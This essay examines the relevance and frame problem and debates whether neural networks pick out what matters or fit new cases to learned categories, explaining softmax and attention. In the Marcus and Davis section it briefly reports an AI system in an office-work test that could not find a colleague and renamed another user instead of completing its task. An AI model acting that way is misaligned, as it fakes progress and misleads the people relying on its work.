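# Do neural networks judge what is relevant, or only fit new cases to learned categories?

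## The relevance problem, and how a neural network handles a new case

The relevance problem is how a finite system picks out the few facts that matter to its situation without first examining everything it knows. People do this routinely, mostly without noticing. It is much less clear how a machine could do it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this since the 1970s, at first over programs that reasoned with stored sentences and explicit rules, and now over neural networks, which learn from examples. Critics hold that a network only fits each new case to the patterns of its training data, whether or not those patterns apply. Others hold that a network learns to pick out what is relevant, given enough data, or that networks of a different design could do so.

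### From the frame problem to the relevance problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that has to take a tea-cup from a cupboard. The robot stores what it knows as a list of sentences: where the cup is, where the tea-pot is, how warm the room is, what the date is. Once the cup is out of the cupboard, the robot has to correct the sentence about the cup's location, but not the one about the room's temperature. If a spoon was lying in the cup, the spoon's location has changed too. The robot could check every sentence if it had only a few dozen, but a robot that knew as much as a person does could hardly do so every time it turned a motor.

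Telling a robot to consider only relevant facts doesn't explain how it can identify them, and which facts are relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, the cup's new position matters if the robot is making tea, because the teapot has to be able to fill it, and the patch of shelf left bare matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard.

The philosopher Dennett illustrates the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first, R1, pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact stored but never infers that moving the wagon will also move the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour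 of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of things to ignore, when its bomb explodes. R2D1 must derive and examine each implication before labelling it, so sorting them all saves no work. The designers need a robot that never has to consider most of the facts.

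The term "frame problem" originally had a narrower meaning. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 as a difficulty in writing about actions in formal logic. Suppose there are two rules: an object has a given colour after someone paints it that colour, and it is in a given place after someone moves it there. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One can add another rule, called a "frame axiom", for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, which is nearly 50,000 for 100 actions and 500 properties.

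It would be better to have a single default, which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this because a new premise never removes an old conclusion, and a default must allow for exceptions, as when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new premises can cancel earlier conclusions. Progress was slow, and some of the early systems gave absurd answers to very simple stories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the logical problem as "more-or-less solved".

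By then philosophers had taken over the name "frame problem". Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, traced how a designer's problem in 1969 became, by 1987, one that the philosopher Jerry Fodor equated with the problem of how the cognitive mind works. Hayes retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", a line that Sperber and Wilson (1996) quote in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*. Hayes had a point about the name. A solution to the logical problem is a compact way of writing down that most things stay the same. It does not tell a robot which of its beliefs to look at, a wider question that is better called the relevance problem.

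The difficulty is in working out what is relevant, not just in searching a large memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can search billions of pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that contains both "banana" and "mandolin". But somebody has to type in the two words. The puzzle is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins, of all things, are relevant to what it is doing.

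### Why relevance is hard to pin down

Fodor was pessimistic because anything might turn out to be relevant. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) contrasted thought with perception, which he believed draws on a restricted store of information. His evidence was that illusions persist even when people know better. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, so the belief that they are equal evidently does not reach the visual system. Fodor saw no such restriction on thought, which he modelled on science, where a fact of botany may count for or against a theory in astronomy, and the support for one hypothesis depends on the support for all the others. If people form beliefs this way, nobody can list in advance the facts that bear on a task. Fodor concluded that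 cognitive science had no idea how a computation could be global in this sense, and would probably have none for a very long time.

Several critics replied that human thought is nothing like this. Sperber and Wilson imagine a host deciding what to cook for Granny. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, so the host settles on osso bucco, without thinking of her remark that good veal is no longer available. They argue that people use some of the relevant evidence but never all of it. On their account, people attend to what is easiest to notice and recall, and continue for as long as the effect on their beliefs is worth the effort. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objected that science is a misleading model because it is public, relies on books and records, and takes months or centuries, while a person's thinking is private and takes seconds or minutes.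 Dietrich and Fields went further and argued that no physical system could meet Fodor's standard, because how a fact bears on a hypothesis usually becomes clear only in hindsight.

These objections to Fodor's ideal of rationality seem right, but a person who considers only part of the evidence still needs a useful part. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, put the difficulty as a dilemma about mental shortcuts. If a shortcut applies only in suitable circumstances, the system has to recognize those circumstances, which again requires judging what is relevant. If it applies everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it leaves out does not matter. Sperber and Wilson argue, however, that what comes easily to mind is not random, because evolution and learning have fitted attention and memory to the things that usually matter. The sight of a snake, for example, brings up beliefs about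 snakes. This is plausible, but the explanation depends mostly on how memory came to be organized, and they say openly that they have no theory of memory of their own.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of artificial intelligence, identified a different problem, a regress. In a passage that Wheeler reproduces, Dreyfus considers a program that must identify two dots in a picture as eyes. To do that, it must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must have separated the shape and hair from the shadows and highlights, but shape and hair are the relevant features only in a setting where faces can be expected, such as a home. The program must recognize that setting by its relevant features too, such as the people in it rather than the clouds. It therefore needs relevant features to identify each context, and a broader context to determine which features are relevant.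 Stored rules of thumb do not help, because the program would need further rules to choose among them. Wheeler adds Terence Horgan and John Tienson's point that a system cannot fetch each item from memory and then judge its relevance, because it would have to fetch everything, and that it is hard to see how it could judge an item before fetching it.

In chess and other small domains, the regress ends in a few basic contexts that need no further interpretation, because the designer can list beforehand everything that could matter. A defender of rules may hope that it ends this way in general. Wheeler's reading of Dreyfus suggests instead that a system could avoid the regress by responding to significant things from the outset. He argues that the regress begins when a system starts from elements with no significance of their own, such as light intensities, and then tries to add significance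 with more elements of the same kind.

Crickets appear to respond to the relevant sound without any part of them deciding which sounds are relevant. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song, and Barbara Webb built a robot to model how. The eardrum nearer to the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Two nerve cells that link her ears to her movement are tuned to the rhythm of her own species' song, so songs with other rhythms don't steer her. Wheeler takes this as a model for solving what he calls the intra-context frame problem, which is how to act fittingly and flexibly within a context. The inter-context frame problem is how to adapt to new contexts when their number is indeterminate and no one can list them in advance. He concedes that it remains mysterious how cricket-like mechanisms could do this, however many are added together. He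 suggests that networks whose parts continually change how one another work might be able to, but calls the evidence far from decisive.

Given Wheeler's distinction, a neural network's success on familiar material is evidence only about how it handles relevance within a context. Testing how it handles a change of context requires unfamiliar conditions.

### What a neural network does with an unfamiliar input

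It is unclear whether the relevance problem arises for neural networks. Much of its philosophical importance came from the assumption that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, and a network need not contain any. But Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, argued that some versions of the problem are hard research questions for any satisfactory account of cognition, whatever it takes thought to be made of. So a network that stores no sentences may still face the problem, and finding out requires looking at how it works.

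A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each carry a number, the weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the outcome to the next layer. The network's input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, and its output is also numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as gradually adjusting the weights to reduce a "loss", a measure of how badly the network does at its task. An algorithm makes small corrections over millions or billions of examples. Nobody has to write a rule about which parts of the input matter. If whiskers help to tell cats from horses, the weights can change so that whiskers count for more.

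Consider a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Its last layer gives a score *z* for each of the three categories, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For *n* categories, the probability of category *i* is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse give exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

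If the network is given a photograph of a teapot, it still computes three scores, and softmax still turns them into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. This leaves nothing for "none of these" unless the designers included such a category. Only the differences between scores affect the result, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the teapot produced low scores for all three categories, softmax would discard that information. The probabilities might come out nearly equal, which a user could read as a sign of doubt, but the formula does not ensure this. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks spread their probabilities this way when given an unfamiliar image.

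A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It usually has a design called the transformer, which relates tokens to one another by an operation called attention. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Here too, softmax divides probability among the items on a fixed list, the vocabulary of tokens. This list is much less limiting than the three animals because tokens can spell out almost any sentence, including "The question makes no sense."

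A network is useful only if it generalizes, that is, gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. It can fail to generalize because of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training sample. For example, a curve flexible enough to pass through ten slightly inaccurate measurements will often swing wildly between them and miss an eleventh. Engineers check for overfitting by testing the network on data held back from the same source. This test does not show how the network will handle out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source or range than the training data. A network trained and tested only on daylight photographs of animals can do very well on new daylight photographs, with no overfitting, and still fail on photographs taken at night.

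The contrast between interpolation and extrapolation is closely related. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction for cases that the training data support well, because they are sufficiently similar to training examples "under an appropriate notion of similarity", and extrapolation as prediction where the data give little or no support. The distinction depends heavily on which notion of similarity is appropriate. A cat photographed at night resembles cats photographed in daylight in outline but not in brightness, so whether it is a new case depends on which features one counts. Calling an input unfamiliar therefore already involves some judgment of relevance.

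The philosopher Nelson Goodman had described a more general form of this difficulty in 1954. He defined "grue" to be true of green things before some future time and of blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not favour the prediction that emeralds will stay green, and the preference must come from something in the learner. Machine-learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever in a learner's design makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well.

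Critics say that neural networks handle new cases by assimilation, treating each one as an instance of something already learned, whether or not it fits. The term comes from the Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who contrasted it with accommodation. A child who knows dogs and calls the first cow she sees a dog has assimilated the cow to a category she already has. She accommodates when she changes her categories to give cows their own. Assimilation is often right, as with a dog of an unfamiliar breed, but it goes wrong when the new case requires a change in the categories. Training resembles accommodation in that it changes a network's weights. After training, developers commonly leave the weights fixed, so an unfamiliar input produces an output without altering what the network has learned. This alone does not prove the critics right, because a network with fixed weights can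 still treat the same item differently in different contexts.

It is easy to confuse whether networks behave as if they knew what was relevant, including in conditions unlike those of their training, with whether their workings explain how a system finds what is relevant. These questions can have different answers. The workings of Webb's cricket model fully explain its selectivity, but it handles only one kind of sound. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. Its replies would always be relevant, but whoever compiled the table would have chosen them. Millière and Buckner note that language models don't work this way, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

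Even so, a model's good performance is weak evidence about what caused it. The model may answer correctly because of some superficial regularity in the questions, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend controlled tests with new material, as well as experiments that find the internal mechanisms behind a model's performance. Wheeler complained that older theories, on which an intelligent agent retrieves just those representations that suit its context, redescribed the ability that needed explaining. Without experiments on internal mechanisms, the statement that a network "has learned what is relevant" is open to the same complaint.

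## The case that networks only fit new cases to learned categories

Critics of neural networks often cite particular mistakes, but their case rests on a more general argument about what a system can learn from a finite number of examples. Different writers supplied different parts of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Any finite set of training examples fits many different generalizations.
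2. The examples alone therefore cannot determine which generalization a network learns. Its design, its starting weights and its training procedure also play a part, and people chose most of these.
3. After training, the network can handle a new situation only by means of the generalization it has learned.
4. What is relevant depends on the situation, in ways that no training set fixes beforehand.
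5. So when a new situation makes something relevant that the learned generalization leaves out, the network treats it as one more case of a familiar kind.

More data would not remove the difficulty, because a larger training set is still finite. But the argument cannot rule out that more data would make the failures too rare to matter much.

### Why examples and similarity do not choose a generalization

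In 1997, the psychologist Gary Marcus trained simple networks to copy numbers from input to output, as he recounts in *Deep Learning* (2018). The networks received each number in binary, with one unit per digit, so 12 was 1100. All the training numbers were even. The networks learned to copy them and could also copy some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they answered 14.

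Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so two rules fit all the training examples: copy every digit, or copy every digit but the last and write 0 there. The rules give different outputs only for odd numbers, so the second rule turns 15 (1111), for example, into 14 (1110). The networks learned the second rule, partly because of how they were trained. The correct output for the last digit was always 0, so training pushed that output unit towards staying off. The training procedure also adjusts each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. Since the last input unit was never on, its connections never changed, and the network could not learn to pass a 1 through.

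Marcus concludes that such networks interpolate within a "training space", a cloud of points around their examples, but cannot extrapolate beyond it. Although 15 lies between two even numbers on the number line, it falls outside the training space, only because the network receives numbers as binary digits and no example had a 1 in the last place. The limits of the space therefore depend partly on how the designer represents numbers.

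The result depends on the network's design. If a network used the same weights for every digit, what it learned about copying a 1 in other positions would also apply to the last position. Marcus acknowledges that convolution, which similarly reuses weights across an image, solves the related problem of recognizing an object wherever it appears, but he denies that this is a general solution.

A network could not avoid such mistakes just by treating each new case like the old cases it most resembles, because things resemble one another in many respects. Goodman's "grue" is an example. A blue emerald found after the date in his definition would resemble the earlier emeralds in being grue, just as a green one would resemble them in being green. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but this depends on which words one starts with. If "bleen" means blue before the date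 and green after it, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, and would find "green" the artificial word.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied the same difficulty to neural networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They preferred networks to programs built on stored rules because a network does not need a theory of its subject, but they suspected that networks might only be "getting a deserved chance to fail". Everyone agreed that an intelligent network must extend what it has learned to further inputs of the same type, and the brothers asked what counts as the same type. If a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer will say that it has failed to generalize, but one could equally say that it was using a different definition of the type. Intelligence tests that ask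 people to continue a sequence of numbers have the same ambiguity. Each sequence has several possible continuations, but most people share a sense of which one is simple and reasonable.

Designers can deal with this by building the network so that it can learn only generalizations they consider acceptable. With enough examples, only one of these will still fit. The brothers accepted that this works for toy problems. In the real world, they argued, much of intelligence is generalizing in ways that suit the context, and a network restricted in this way has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context. They suggested that a network might share our sense of what is appropriate only if it had the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain, along with human needs and a humanlike body.

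Leaving the network unrestricted creates a different problem. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) pointed out that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine them all. Two networks that start from different weights can agree on every training case and give completely different answers to new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either. They also said that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicizing the one that did best on further tests. But they showed only that networks *can* diverge like this. If separately trained networks usually generalize alike, something in their design or their data must be favouring one generalization, and we would still need to ask whether it is a good one.

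### The network that learned the weather

The brothers also told a story about an army project in the early days of neural networks. Researchers trained a network to distinguish photographs of woods with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without tanks. It did well, even on photographs held back from training. Then they took more photographs in the same woods, and the network failed completely. Someone later noticed that the training photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows, and testing it on the held-back photographs could not reveal this because they came from the same two sets.

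Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend", and it probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected decades of retellings and could trace none of them to a first-hand report. The retellings differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in film development.

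Branwen thinks the story grew out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, probably in the early 1960s, about a network that could detect tanks in pictures, at which he suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody appears to have shown that he was right. The talk may have been about a system that the researchers Kanal and Randall built in 1962 and 1963 to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Preliminary studies for the project also described a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so the system may have been unable to make the mistake in the story.

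Branwen accepts that networks can learn accidental features of a data set, as documented cases show, but considers this particular error much less likely now. Engineers commonly vary the brightness of training images, and they often start with a network already trained on a large and varied collection.

The story would be limited evidence even if true. The network received two piles of photographs and no indication that the difference had anything to do with tanks. A person given the same two piles without an explanation might also have sorted them by the weather. This fits the brothers' view that a generalization seems reasonable only to those who share a sense of what stands out. But it also suggests the network failed partly because it had little information about what the researchers wanted.

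### When the situation changes what matters

A designer generally cannot identify the relevant features once and train a network to use them, because different features matter in different situations. Drivers, for example, learn to stop at red and go at green, but after an accident a police officer may wave them through a red light, and then the colour of the light no longer matters. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus’ Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, uses this example against systems that first assign a meaning to each object and then reason about what to do. It also works against a network that has learned to respond to the colour. Engineers could add scenes with police officers to the training data, but nobody can list everything else that might make a green light irrelevant, such as a fallen tree or an approaching ambulance.

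Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, report an example of assimilation in machine translation. They gave Google Translate a German sentence that means "We ordered Mehl to run", where Mehl is a soldier's surname. "Mehl" is also the German word for flour, and the program translated the sentence as "we have ordered flour to run". Its training data had paired "Mehl" with "flour" many times, but included too few sentences that use a surname alone, as soldiers do.

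They blame the encoding of each sentence, which they say discards all information about context. This is not quite right about the transformer, the design they discuss, because attention allows "ordered" and "run" to affect how it translates "Mehl". The two words evidently did not affect this translation enough, but that failure does not show that the design makes using the context impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue, more generally, that a statistical model depends on a stable environment. In their view, if the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes even slightly, the model soon becomes invalid, and it gives no warning because nothing in it detects the failure. They cite spam filters, which need frequent retraining as the messages change. The point about warnings is serious, because softmax produces probabilities for any input. But the claim that any slight change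 invalidates a model is too strong, since a change that does not affect the features a network relies on may do no harm.

A small change can do harm when it does affect those features. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A DeepMind system learned to play it very well, and a widely circulated video claimed that the system "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall is the best technique. Marcus objects to this description. Researchers at Vicarious tested a later system on altered versions, and it failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus infers that the systems had no robust concept of a wall or a paddle and had learned only what to do in a narrow set of circumstances.

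Some had expected networks to avoid the frame problem because they need not store sentences. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) considered "intrinsic" representations, which work somewhat like a scale model of a room. Moving a toy chair in the model also changes its distance from every other object, without a rule for each distance. Networks seemed suited to this because they spread information about each item over many units. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that a network could encode and process large amounts of complexly structured information in this form, or that the models of the time could grow to a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was just as serious for networks. Their doubts were largely about scale, and networks are now much larger, so this part of the case needs testing again on current systems.

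In 2018, Marcus asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether a student should major in mathematics or neuroscience, and remarked that "No training set will tell us that." He argued that networks excel at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories, whereas open-ended questions require people to combine knowledge from very different sources. Language models have since made such questions much less of an obstacle.

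Around the turn of 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis conceded in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later* that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes the two had found in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. But they argued that new mistakes had replaced the old ones. One model's answers implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. In a test of AI systems on office work, a system could not find the colleague it needed to question on a chat platform, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The name was useful only for finding the right person, so renaming someone else did not help. Marcus and Davis held that developers can fix any one example, but that new ones keep appearing because there is no robust underlying solution.

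The systems Marcus and Davis describe are now nearly two years old. The steady supply of new mistakes may also arise because developers patch individual examples while the underlying weakness remains, as Marcus and Davis believe, or because critics search for harder cases as models improve in general. To tell which, researchers would have to choose new problems without selecting ones that a particular model gets wrong, and see whether the failure rate falls.

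### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a reason why impressive results might not settle the dispute. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. If a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used more general abilities to learn it. We cannot infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and it may be unable to do anything else.

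Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it can master a wider range of tasks, including ones less like those it has met, with less prior knowledge and experience. He also distinguishes degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new examples from a known source, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization means handling unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that machine learning had always been concerned with local generalization, and that only humans and possibly some other animals were capable of extreme generalization.

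He adds that the situation should be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers may have worked out what matters and built in the answer, much as the Dreyfus brothers feared. It is hard to know whether a situation is new to a system trained on a large part of what people have written.

Chollet's argument shows that a network could be highly skilled even if it only assimilates, and that a fair test must limit preparation. It doesn't show that networks only assimilate. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as such a test. AI systems now do well on the original puzzles, but researchers still use his distinction. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that produces the right answer has acquired the underlying rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar accuracy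 differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that scores alone don't show.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The same caution applies to relevance, since a system that needed an enormous amount of data to learn to pick out what matters would score badly on Chollet's measure but could still have learned to do it.

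### Does the argument apply to people too?

People also learn from finite experience. A child who has seen a hundred dogs could generalize from them in countless ways, and something she inherited or learned earlier makes her favour one. In a new situation, she can draw only on what she already has. If the argument shows that networks only fit new cases to learned categories, it seems to show the same about people. Yet people often notice what matters in situations unlike any they have met. So either the argument is unsound, or some difference between networks and people makes it apply only to networks.

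The case depends on the claim that a learner can handle a new situation only by using what it has learned. In one sense this is true of everyone. But it means that the learner must fit new cases to existing categories only if it has learned a fixed set of categories or responses. It might instead have learned how to form new categories, or how to work out which features matter in an unfamiliar case. To distinguish networks from people, the critics need to show that people have such an ability and networks lack it.

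Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution has tuned human beings to their environment. On their view, mechanisms hardwired into the brain assign meaning to things according to their relevance to survival, and infants know much about solid objects before they learn the grammar of their language. The Dreyfus brothers similarly appeal to the kind of brain and the needs that people share. These answers help to explain why people agree about which generalizations are reasonable. But on these accounts people mainly start with better biases, and evolution did not prepare anyone specifically for traffic lights. Chollet notes that people today cope with situations that nobody met during human evolution. Inherited biases could explain this only if they included a fairly general ability to learn, and the critics would then have to explain why a network could not have that ability too.

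In their 1992 article, the Dreyfus brothers gave a different answer, using the example of chess masters. Two masters tend to agree about a position even though they have played different games in a different order, so experience alone does not explain their agreement. The brothers suggested that both began with similar lessons, such as rules about controlling the centre of the board. Experience later replaced the rules, but the common start kept the masters' judgments from drifting too far apart. The brothers proposed that a network should likewise acquire concepts before it learns from large numbers of cases. They thought this would be immensely difficult, but their proposal concerns training and does not imply that networks are incapable of the result.

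Marcus argues that people can represent abstract relationships between variables, as in algebra. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, a listener can immediately tell whether a friend has one. In experiments by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants picked up abstract rules from two minutes of made-up words. A variable can stand for anything, including things outside the training space, so a person who understands "copy x" will copy 15 as readily as 14. This would explain how people get beyond familiar cases. But it counts against networks only if they can't learn to use variables, and his evidence came from particular networks. In 2018, Marcus wrote only that deep learning had no general solution "as yet".

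These answers don't show that training couldn't give a network a general way to work out what is relevant. If examples alone do not determine what a network learns, something else must favour one generalization over the others. The favoured one could be a procedure that takes the rest of the situation into account, rather than a list of categories. The network might then treat a red light differently when a police officer is present.

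## The case that networks learn what is relevant

Dreyfus's regress arises for a system that has to decide which facts are relevant before it can think about them. Defenders of neural networks reply that a network has no separate step of deciding. Its weights hold what it has learned, and it uses them to turn every input into an output. Anything it has learned that is relevant to the input affects the output, and the rest has little effect. Unlike Dennett's R2D1, a network of a given size does roughly the same number of calculations for each input, however much of what it has learned is irrelevant to it.

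*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper on human values and AI, claims that AI has in this way "side-stepped the frame problem". A system goes straight to the next steps that its training has shown to be most relevant in similar contexts, without working through every logically possible sequence of events. But any two situations are similar in some respects, as Goodman's emeralds are, so the reply still needs an account of how a network comes to respond to the respects that matter.

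### Understanding as recognition

Churchland (1989), a philosopher who studied the neural networks of the time, argued that to understand something is to recognize it as a case of a familiar type. His former student Matthew Brown illustrates the idea in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) with a network that learns to classify faces as male or female. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity in the units between input and output. The pattern is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. During training, typical male faces come to occupy one region of this space and typical female faces another, with ambiguous faces near the border. The most typical pattern in each region is a prototype. A blurred photograph may still produce a pattern close to the right prototype, and the network then classifies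 it correctly.

On this account, two things are similar if their points are close together, and training determines the dimensions. In *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's book, McCauley (1993) explains that a network settles on whatever dimensions reduce its errors most. Two photographs of one face in different light can therefore be close together even though their brightness differs almost everywhere. McCauley adds that the account makes sense of how quickly people remember things, because a cue activates the pattern directly, without a search through a list in memory.

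Churchland applied this to human perception and science as well as to machines. He held that recognizing, categorizing and understanding an explanation are "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". For example, once biologists recognize some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA, they understand why the squiggles play no central part in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. New theories can come about this way too, as when the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens came to understand light by treating it as a wave, like sound. Churchland thought most conceptual revolutions in science similarly applied an old framework to a new subject.

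If he was right, assimilation is how understanding ordinarily works, in people too. Huygens fitted a new case to a category he already had, and we don't fault him for it. Critics of neural networks would then need to show that networks choose the wrong category too often or fail to notice when no category fits, not just that they fit new cases to learned categories.

But the account does not explain how Huygens found the right category. Churchland says that Huygens saw light in a new context, which he supplied "largely by himself". McCauley objects that this describes the achievement without explaining how anyone does it. If clues to the context arrive in the same input as the thing to be understood, the network also has to distinguish the clues from that thing, which is a large part of the relevance problem.

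Churchland's work also bears on the Dreyfus brothers' worry that networks with different starting weights might give the same answers on every training case but different answers on new ones. According to McCauley, Churchland thought that networks with different training histories usually divide their spaces into much the same categories. But he also thought that two networks with nearly identical categories could respond differently to novel inputs, because their weights differ. So the brothers' worry remains for unfamiliar cases.

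Brown argues that Churchland's framework applies to language models with only minor changes, because the technical advances since Churchland proposed it are "mostly insignificant from a philosophical point of view". This seems to underrate attention. McCauley asked how a network could use one part of its input as context for another, and attention is one way to do that.

### How attention works

The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* traces attention to a problem in machine translation. Earlier systems compressed a whole sentence into a single list of numbers before translating it, and often lost information from the beginning of long sentences. In 2015, Bahdanau and colleagues let the system use all its earlier states and weight them by relevance. Two years later, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which relies on attention alone and can process all the tokens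 at once.

A transformer represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention then updates the vector in five steps:

1. The model multiplies the vector by three matrices, which are grids of numbers learned in training. This produces three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents what the token needs from other tokens, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
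2. To score how much one token bears on another, the model multiplies the first token's key by the second token's query, entry by entry, and adds up the results.
3. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
4. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. It uses the sum to update the vector it started with.

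If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula covers the last four steps:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the score for every pair of tokens. Softmax works on each row separately.

In "He had no money for the ferry, so he swam the river to the far bank", suppose that, for the word "bank", "river" gets a score of 4 and "money" a score of 0, and that d is 4. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, and their exponentials are about 7.39 and 1. If we ignore the other words, "river" gets a weight of 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and "money" gets 0.12. Suppose the value of "river" is (1, 0) and the value of "money" is (0, 1), with the first number standing for landscape and the second for finance. Then "bank" receives (0.88, 0.12), which is mostly landscape. In "She crossed the river to pay her money into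 the bank", the scores might be reversed, and "bank" would then receive (0.12, 0.88). These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer, with entries that seldom have such clear meanings. The division by √d matters because longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Without it, even the scores of 4 and 0 would give "river" a weight of 0.98 and "money" only 0.02.

Both sentences contain "river", "money" and "bank", but the scores differ because "bank" has a different query in each. In the first layer the scores would differ very little, since a word starts with the same vector in every sentence, apart from information about its position. By a later layer, "bank" has taken in information from "swam" and "far" in one sentence and from "pay" and "into" in the other, which changes its query. Svozil (2025), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models*, describes these changing vectors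 as the transformer's way of dealing with words that have several meanings. Each layer also has several sets of query, key and value matrices, called heads, which work in parallel. Millière and Buckner explain that different heads can specialize in different relationships, such as those between a verb and its subject or between a pronoun and the noun it stands for.

The program Dreyfus described had nowhere to start, because it could not recognize the eyes without the face, or the face without the setting. A transformer can process all parts of its input at once. Each token supplies context for others (in most language models, only for later ones), and each layer works on the partly interpreted tokens from the layer before, so features and context can gradually shape each other. This process stops after a fixed number of layers, which avoids an infinite regress, but the model may not have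 found the right interpretation by then. Attention weights must also sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and irrelevant text can distract a language model.

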